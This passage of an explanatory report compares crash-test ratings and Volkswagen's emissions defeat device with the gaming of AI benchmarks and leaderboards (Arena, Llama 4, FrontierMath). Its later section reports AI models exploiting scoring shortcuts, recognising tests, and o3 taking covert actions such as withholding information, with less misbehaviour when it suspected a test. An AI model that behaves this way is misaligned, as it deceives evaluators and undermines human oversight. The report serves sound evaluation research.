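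IIHS ran the test on the driver's side only, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. Carmakers responded quickly. By June 2016, thirteen of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

That year IIHS took seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and its door came open. The Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off.

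When engineers took the bumper covers off the RAV4 and the Rogue, they could see differences between the left and right sides. The Forester looked the same on both sides but performed much worse on the right, probably because Subaru had used stronger or thicker metal on the left. Inspection therefore could not replace another crash test.

A smaller experiment helps to show that carmakers had strengthened whichever parts testers measured. IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Testers in countries that drive on the left had been running that test on the right-hand side for years, and carmakers sell the same models there. Only IIHS ran the 25% test, and always on the left.

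Whether this counts as gaming depends on what buyers thought the rating meant. Drivers were better protected, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. But a passenger could easily have assumed a good rating covered both front seats. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

A less excusable example came from Ford, which in 2015 added structural parts to the F-150 pickup with the larger cab but not to the version with the smaller cab. The larger version earned a good small-overlap rating and an award. When IIHS crashed the smaller one, the steering column moved back nearly eight inches towards the dummy's chest, and the structure earned a poor rating. Ford replied that it had started with the version that made up 83% of retail sales and was adding protection to the others, Autoblog (2015) reported.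 That order was sensible, but it left people who had already bought the smaller cab without the added protection.

### How much credit the ratings deserve

Better-rated cars could be safer for reasons other than the ratings. Kullgren and colleagues found that cars had improved steadily since the early 1980s, long before Euro NCAP existed. Cars launched between 2015 and 2018 had a 58% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than those launched between 1980 and 1984. Competition, new technology and tighter laws all contributed. If most of the two-star cars in their data were older models, some of the gap between two-star and five-star cars reflects this general progress.

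Euro NCAP's supporters said in 2017 that its tests had helped to save more than 78,000 lives. The footnote describes this figure as an estimate of car-occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015, which is a different claim, because other causes prevented many of those deaths. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV considers the tests' net effect hard to quantify, partly because all cars have become safer over the last few decades and there is little data on how many cars with each rating are on the road.

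The SUVs with a stronger driver's side are the clearest evidence that ratings can change how cars are built. No law required the small-overlap test, so regulation does not explain why carmakers strengthened that side. General progress does not explain it either, because it would have improved both sides.

For other features, ratings and regulation are harder to separate because the rules sometimes came after the ratings. IIHS began rating head restraints in 1995, and federal standards for their size and position caught up with its requirements in 2010. It began rating roof strength in 2009, and a similar federal standard took effect gradually between 2013 and 2017. An outside tester can show a regulator that a stricter rule is practical, but the regulator still has to write it.

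### Moving the barrier

IIHS responded to the passenger-side results by adding a passenger-side rating in 2017 and requiring an acceptable score for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first thirteen midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side* (2017). The 2016 results were for SUVs, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. But several of the midsize cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the test, and IIHS had said more than a year earlier that it was considering the test. Five of seven small SUVs in a later round also earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023 almost every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

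Safe Home Alabama's *Tough Test for Pickups* reports that after the F-150 episode, IIHS decided to crash the two most popular versions of each large pickup. IIHS has also replaced tests that had become too easy. Its current side test delivers 82% more energy than the original. In 2022, IIHS added a back-seat dummy to the 40% frontal test because protection had improved less for rear passengers than for drivers.

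When testers add tests one at a time, carmakers can strengthen each newly measured point and neglect the rest. Choosing tests at random is cheaper and covers more. If carmakers had known in 2012 that IIHS would choose at random which side to hit, they would have had to strengthen both. Euro NCAP chooses the individual cars at random, but its rules commit it to one version of each model, even where another might do worse in a particular crash, so a European carmaker could repeat Ford's trick.

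Lie and Tingvall warned in 2002 that a car designed entirely for good test results might not do well on the road, and urged researchers to keep checking crash records. Cars can't yet detect a crash test and adjust to it, whereas Volkswagen's diesel software did recognise an emissions test.

Frequent changes to the tests also have drawbacks. A five-star car from 2008 and one from 2018 passed different tests, so The AA advises buyers to compare only cars from the same era. More tests also take more time and money. To let more vehicles compete for its award, IIHS agreed to accept carmakers' own video and data from passenger-side tests, which it checks by occasionally running crash tests itself. That is a step back towards self-testing, though a carmaker that submitted false data would risk being caught by anyone who repeated the test on the same model.

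### Why carmakers cared

Euro NCAP and IIHS can't fine a carmaker or stop it selling a car, but they can affect its sales. IIHS surveyed dealers after publishing its first small-overlap crash-test results. Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after the car was rated good than in the week before. Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise for the Forester, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which was rated poor, fell 2%, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013). This evidence is weak because it covers only one week of sales and relies on dealers' reports.

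Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, use a better method. IIHS changes the requirements for its Top Safety Pick award from year to year, so a model can gain or lose the award without performing any differently in a crash. Using sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019, and holding each model's test results constant, they estimate that the award raises demand by about 11%, which would lift an average model's market share from 0.6% to 0.66%. Some of the increase comes from carmakers and dealers advertising the award. This benefits an evaluator, since the winners pay to publicise its work.

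Stars and awards also let buyers compare cars at a glance, which a long technical report does not. The tests recur with each new model, so companies have a reason to improve bad scores and keep good ones. Public scorecards of AI companies use the same format, but grades will have less effect if customers don't choose a chatbot by its developer's safety record.

The effect of a safety rating depends on what buyers will pay for. Car buyers want to survive a crash, but they will seldom pay more to protect pedestrians. Euro NCAP rated pedestrian protection from the beginning, on a separate four-star scale, yet carmakers that competed hard on occupant safety did very little about it. When the European Commission wrote its account, one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had earned three. The Commission expected improvement only when new legislation came into force.

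Car fronts later became less dangerous to pedestrians. In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues attribute this to both regulation and consumer tests. From January 2009, Euro NCAP combined adult, child and pedestrian protection in a single overall star rating, so a carmaker that wanted to advertise five stars had to provide some protection for pedestrians.

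## The Volkswagen emissions case

In 2013 a small team at West Virginia University (WVU) drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens, and both emitted nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and asthma attacks, at many times the US limit. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed its cars to cheat on official tests. It eventually agreed to pay about $20 billion in the United States.

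The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that supplies research to environmental regulators, paid for the study. European researchers had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit on the road. US limits were stricter, so the ICCT expected diesels sold in America to be much cleaner, WVU Magazine reports. It hoped to show that carmakers could build clean diesels for any market, and was not looking for fraud.

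The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). That sum leaves out the portable measuring equipment, which cost about $250,000, and the WVU laboratory's work on it since the late 1990s. Around then, US regulators caught several makers of truck engines using software that let the engines pollute more on the road than in tests. The makers paid $1 billion in a settlement, and WVU worked with them to develop the first mobile measuring system. The cheap study of 2013 therefore owed a lot to this earlier and much more expensive enforcement case.

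### Out of the laboratory

Before selling a model in the United States, a carmaker must show that the model meets emissions limits on a chassis dynamometer, where the wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main city test lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Because the schedule is fixed, results are comparable and anyone can repeat them, but carmakers also know exactly what to expect. Dan Carder, who ran the WVU laboratory, compared this to giving students the exam questions in advance.

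A portable emissions measurement system measures a car's pollution on the road. It samples gas from the tailpipe and records the exhaust flow and the car's speed, so engineers can calculate how many grams of each pollutant the car emits per mile. The instruments, gas bottles and two people added about 300 kilograms to each Volkswagen, bringing its weight to roughly a tenth above the figure used in the official test. That difference is far too small to explain the emissions the team measured.

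The team couldn't find diesel cars to rent near home, so it went to Los Angeles and got a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 from two rental agencies and a private owner. It didn't need the manufacturers' permission to test them. The engineers drove on motorways, in city traffic and up a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres.

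The US limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's clean-air regulator, tested the same Jetta and Passat on a dynamometer in its laboratory. Both passed, with emissions at about half the limit or less.

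The cars passed in the laboratory, so a broken exhaust system probably didn't cause their high emissions on the road. Faulty readings were also unlikely, because the team had checked its portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments. The BMW met the limit on most real roads, which showed that a large diesel could do so. Cold starts didn't explain the results either, since the road tests began with warm engines, which usually pollute less.

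But the study did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Hills, traffic and exhaust temperature all affect emissions, and the Passat met the limit on flat stretches of the Seattle trip with cruise control on. The United States had no on-road emissions test for cars, so exceeding the laboratory limit on the road was not in itself an offence. Thompson and colleagues called the cars Vehicles A, B and C and confined their conclusions to those three.

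John German of the ICCT immediately suspected cheating but thought nobody should accuse a company of it without being absolutely sure, according to MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat*. This caution also reduced the legal risk. The WVU team avoided Stiftung Warentest's mistake with Ritter's chocolate by publishing its measurements and leaving the question of Volkswagen's intentions to the regulators.

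### How the software recognised a test

A defeat device is a part or software that weakens a car's emissions controls in normal driving without a permitted reason, such as preventing engine damage. Volkswagen's managers realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel that both met the coming US limits and appealed to enough American buyers. They chose to cheat with a defeat device instead, as the company admitted in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*.

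Computer scientists at UC San Diego and Ruhr University later worked out how the device operated. They got copies of the engine software from Volkswagen's maintenance website and from car enthusiasts. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that the software treated a drive as a possible test until something ruled that out. It compared the distance covered since the start with stored curves that matched official test schedules. An ordinary journey soon strayed from all of them, for instance when the driver joined a motorway too early or sat in a traffic jam, and the software then switched to a dirtier mode.

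Later versions of the software also checked the steering wheel, because a driver has no reason to turn it when the car is on rollers. For some of the stored schedules, the software ruled out a test if the wheel was held more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second.

If the software occasionally mistook a commute for a test, the car ran clean, which did Volkswagen little harm. But in 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that these cars were spending too long in test mode. The company activated the steering check to detect tests more precisely, first in new cars and then, through software updates, in cars that customers already owned. It told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

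Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406. They also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017), that car ran its emissions controls only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after starting, about as long as many official tests last.

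US authorities checked carmakers' results by retesting 10–15% of new models in their own laboratories, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. But the software could also recognise the standard test when regulators repeated it. The WVU team could detect the excess emissions without knowing how the software worked, because almost any real journey would trigger the dirtier mode.

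### Eighteen months of false explanations

The ICCT gave its data to CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Some Volkswagen employees knew the results by March 2014, two months before the final report. In April a task force briefed a manager on the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the device. Managers decided to hide it while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October Volkswagen staff told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the high emissions. The company also carried out a voluntary recall, which did not fix the problem.

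CARB kept asking more specific questions and testing the cars itself. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the WVU team, credits the agency with having "carried the torch". The university and the ICCT could have asked the same questions, but Volkswagen would have been free to ignore them.

CARB and the EPA could also stop Volkswagen from selling new cars, because each model year needed their certificates. This power did not work at first. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 cars with the larger 3-litre engine until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that those cars did not have the same problem. Audi falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

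The regulators also threatened to withhold certificates for other 2016 models, and Volkswagen's managers asked for a briefing in July. On 18 August they approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day. Under the script, Volkswagen would continue to conceal the device in the hope of getting the 2016 cars with the smaller 2-litre engine approved. But at the meeting, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer.

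Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. On 18 September, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. CARB's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, credited WVU and the ICCT with raising the questions that led to the investigation.

The threat to block sales probably made continued stalling costly for Volkswagen. The threat alone did not make the company honest, since the day before the truth came out, its managers were still planning to lie. Without the employee who ignored the script, the regulators might have waited longer for an explanation.

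European authorities had the same information about Volkswagen and did not investigate, according to Transport & Environment. Carmakers in Europe could choose among national certification authorities and paid them directly, which gave the authorities a reason to be lenient. After the scandal broke, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the legal limit, and average emissions were more than six times that limit, the University of Michigan reports. The consequences were much milder than in the United States, partly because carmakers did not hide their devices but claimed that legal exemptions covered them. Measurements as bad as some of the Passat's therefore did not lead to American-style penalties.

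### Penalties and repairs

Volkswagen's chief executive resigned within days of the EPA's announcement. The company said the problem could affect 11 million cars worldwide, and its shares fell 40% below their pre-crisis value.

The EPA and CARB began to screen diesel cars for defeat devices with tests beyond the standard schedules. In November 2015 the EPA issued a second notice of violation, for the 3-litre cars. Volkswagen denied the charge the same day, but less than three weeks later Audi conceded that those cars had a defeat device too. CARB had approved the 2016 versions in March, relying on an assurance from Audi that only the new tests showed to be false.

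Repairs were slow. In January 2016 CARB rejected Volkswagen's plan for recalling the 2-litre cars because it lacked detail and did not adequately address how the repairs would affect performance, emissions and safety, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. Regulators approved the first modifications a year later and were still approving others in July 2018, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

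Volkswagen agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion over the 2-litre cars and $1 billion over the 3-litre cars. In January 2017 it also agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Together, these amounts come to roughly $34,000 for each of the about 590,000 cars involved. A grand jury indicted six executives and employees. Volkswagen also had to start testing its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

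### Could the same method work for AI?

An evaluator can subscribe to a chatbot as easily as the WVU team rented a Jetta. It can also copy the team's method by giving the model a standard test and a realistic version of the same task, then comparing the results. This comparison is especially useful with models that recognise tests. As with the Jetta, the evaluator can find a difference without knowing its cause.

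The comparison with cars is weaker in other ways. Volkswagen could not watch the road tests, but a chatbot's developer can see the testers' questions unless the testers can download the model and run it themselves. Outside testers have no access to unreleased models. Diesels emit nitrogen oxides on every journey, so a few weeks of driving gave the team plenty of data, but some of the worst AI failures may be too rare for a small team to encounter in ordinary use. Testers also can't let someone build a weapon to see how much a chatbot helps.

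The WVU team also had a legal limit to compare its results with. The limit applied only to laboratory tests, but hardly anyone would argue that emitting 35 times as much on the road was acceptable. No law limits how often a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice. Evaluators can partly make up for this by using a developer's own claims as the standard. If a company reports that its model refuses 99% of requests to help with cyberattacks, and outsiders find that it refuses only 60%, the discrepancy needs explaining even if nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate.

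Someone must still have the power to demand an explanation from the developer. A developer in the United States does not need a government certificate to release an AI model, so regulators cannot hold up its next product as CARB and the EPA could with Volkswagen's. If regulators gain that power, they will also need a way to check what developers tell them, which is why some proposed AI audits are designed to withstand deliberate deception. CARB could have blocked the 3-litre cars in March 2015, but it allowed them because it believed Audi.

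## AI benchmarks and leaderboards: how developers have influenced their own scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 300 mathematics problems that a computer can mark. A preference leaderboard has no answer key. People see two models' replies to the same question and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine the models' ranking. Like star ratings for cars, both kinds of score let buyers and investors compare products quickly, and developers include good scores in their launch announcements.

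The best-known preference leaderboard began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. In April 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types in any question, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor then votes for one answer or declares a tie.

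Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to find the scores that best fit all the votes. Counting wins alone would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. If two models have scores A and B, the first should beat the second with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

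The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. It also accepts voters' preferences whatever the reason for them, and a voter may prefer an answer because it is friendly or confident rather than because it is correct.

### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, which Willison quoted, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" of the mid-sized model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. That version ranked second, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), but it was not the version that people could download.

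In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested version to please human voters. They published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the downloadable version to the site. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable version ranked around 32nd, below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

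heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Few readers would have guessed from that word that the high-scoring model was unavailable to them. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was critical of Meta's AI division by then, but Maverick's fall of some thirty places supports his account. Arena had tested the model that Meta supplied, whereas Euro NCAP prevents this kind of substitution by choosing its own test cars.

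### Publishing the best of many tries

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 versions of its models on Arena under false names before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had tested ten. Developers could see the results privately and choose which model to release, and the public never saw the other scores. The paper draws on about two million votes and 243 models, but its count of private tests comes from a sample of some 5,800 contests collected in early 2025. Many of its authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, as the paper acknowledges.

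Publishing only the best result inflates a score even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a developer submits five copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Each copy gets different questions and voters, so luck moves the measured scores to, say, 1191, 1204, 1197, 1212 and 1196. The average is still 1200, but the developer publishes 1212. The inflation grows with the number of copies: if luck typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the best of two copies will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

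Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlapped in both cases, so luck could explain much of the second gap as well. A developer that published only the higher score would still have ranked above the models in between.

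Developers can legitimately test several versions of a model and release the best one, but the version Arena's voters like best may be no better at anything else, as the case of Llama 4 suggested. Competitors who submit one version and publish its score are also at a disadvantage if they don't know that others are choosing from 27 versions.

The paper also found that a few companies received much more of Arena's data than others. Contests supply developers with real people's questions, which they can use for training. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

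To see whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained a model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved much less on other tasks.

### Arena's reply

Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and it had helped Cohere itself test nine models in 2025. But Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups, and smaller developers may not have known what they were allowed to do. Arena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not been clear.

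Arena also accused the paper of understating the share of data that went to open models, which Arena put at 40.9%. The two sides hardly disagree about this, since Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. The much lower number that Arena criticized covers only fully open-source models.

Arena's objection to the training experiment was stronger. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there does not prove that a model would rise on the real leaderboard. In response, the paper cites a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that figure describes models in general and might not hold for one trained on Arena's own data.

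The main dispute was over how much private testing inflates a score. The paper's summary of its simulation reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but its fuller account reports about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena said these numbers depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing fifty versions with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

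The two sides seem to have measured different things. The best of fifty scores is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so Arena's 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes. A 50-point gain from the best of twenty would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible only if the versions really differ.

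Arena is right that new votes gradually remove the effect of luck. If a score starts 15 points too high by chance and the model then receives as many new votes as it had before, the combined score will be about 7.5 points too high. But new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from suiting the voters' tastes, because the new voters probably have similar tastes.

### What Arena changed

Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough post-release votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the developer doesn't release that model. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243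 models to voters, while its official list of retired models contained only 47.

It did not adopt the paper's most important proposals, which were to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Developers can still test several versions, withdraw one early and receive the results privately.

Arena has meanwhile become a business. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that the second round valued it at $1.7 billion and that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The research firm Sacra estimates in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that by June 2026 Arena was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

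Arena is therefore no longer a civil society evaluator, and it has a much larger conflict of interest than Consumer Reports has from its licence fees. Customer payments make private testing harder to end, because publishing every disappointing result would upset the companies that pay for the tests. Those payments can't explain why private testing began, since Arena allowed it before offering a paid service.

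### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that would take specialists hours or days. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

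The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems did not know about OpenAI's funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules, such as not discussing the problems by email, to keep them from leaking.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the questions and would get every solution except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid for the work. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch had told only some of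 them.

An Epoch staff member admitted on the forum that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. The staff member added that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Commenters replied that OpenAI could benefit even without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Developers could do the same on Arena, but outsiders would not be able to count OpenAI's attempts as they could there.

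The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath. That was understandable as a judgment of Epoch's openness, but nobody had shown that the scores were wrong. Epoch's lead mathematician believed o3's result was genuine but acknowledged that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

When Epoch tested the o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10% on FrontierMath, lower than OpenAI had reported in December. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap as a reason to examine such claims closely. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, given the model more computing power, or run a different set of problems. Such choices can greatly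 affect scores. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%.

Epoch could later check for memorisation by comparing scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on those Epoch holds back. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

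| OpenAI model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained these models on the solutions, the scores in the first column should be clearly higher. On Tier 4 they are lower, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. This is decent evidence against memorisation, but Tier 4 had only 48 private problems, and the held-back ones may have been easier. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI can also read the held-back questions, so it could have worked out some answers itself. The figures provide no evidence about o3.

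Epoch AI has since become much more open about its funding. Its FrontierMath pages disclose OpenAI's funding and access, and it lists the large donations it receives with their amounts, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the model's score of 2% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

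Most developers seem to report their scores honestly. Epoch AI ran its own tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and most of the scores that developers had published closely matched its results. The comparison covered only the best model from each developer, and it can't show how many other models a company tried first.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can also distort its own score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could usually complete tasks that take humans up to about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or their scoring, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

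Reviewers can discount a shortcut once they notice it, but test awareness is harder to deal with because the transcript may show only good behaviour. The most obvious sign is a model writing in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all did this, according to their system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects these and other measurements.

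Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail on purpose by indicating that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But OpenAI reports that its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, though it is hard to know what the model would have done if it had thought the threat was real.

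An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI provides better evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning directly instead of relying on a correlation. They measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the people it was working for. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

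Models may also recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned a test 0.8% of the time. Using a newer method, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned being tested. These percentages come from different tests and methods, so they don't show whether awareness is increasing.

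A model that can tell when it is being tested may look safer than it is. Take a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 2% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects none of 1,000 test runs, the evaluator will see about 20 failures. If it recognises half of them as tests, the evaluator will see about ten, and if it recognises 95%, about one. In that last case, the evaluator would underestimate the model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use by a factor of twenty. The effect on o3 was much weaker, since it still took covert actions when thinking about being tested.

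Test awareness can arise unintentionally, unlike Volkswagen's defeat device. Apollo Research attributes it to general reasoning skills that models acquire in training. Apollo has an interest in stressing the problem because it wants more access for evaluators like itself, but developers also report test awareness in their own system cards.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

Held-out questions stop a developer from training a model on the answers. But the developer can usually see the questions when the evaluator runs the test, so they can only be held out once. Epoch avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it through another company, Fireworks, which was possible only because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model. Preference leaderboards can't use this protection because they have no answers to hold back. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath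 Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch announced it had addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Even good questions eventually become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, so that part of the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

Disclosing who paid for a benchmark lets readers decide how far to trust its results, and it would have let FrontierMath's contributors decide whether to take part. But disclosure doesn't give evaluators another source of money. Epoch had approached several potential funders before it accepted OpenAI's offer, although one LessWrong commenter estimated that the whole benchmark cost only $400,000 to $2 million. Disclosing private runs would show more directly when a developer has published only the best of many scores. Arena could disclose the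 tests run on its own site, but developers can run most public benchmarks privately as often as they like, and no outsider could check the number of runs they reported.

Testing a model again after its release catches substitutions and lucky scores. Retesting moved Maverick from second place to about 32nd in less than a week. By then the announcement had already spread widely, and a correction seldom gets as much attention. Retesting also does nothing about harm that happens before release, or about models that a company only uses internally. A model may still recognise a standard test after release if it looks like a test.

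Deeper access is the only one of these remedies aimed at test awareness. People disagree about how much access evaluators should get, but Apollo Research asks for at least the model's unedited reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the internal activity in which Anthropic found the unspoken signs of test awareness. Apollo also wants outside evaluators to be able to use any tool a developer has for making its model less aware of being tested. OpenAI says that since GPT-5 it has shown METR and Apollo reasoning records when they needed them. Even with full access, evaluators would have to interpret signals that researchers don't yet fully understand, and a developer that disliked their conclusions could refuse them access to its next model.

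## Public scorecards of AI companies

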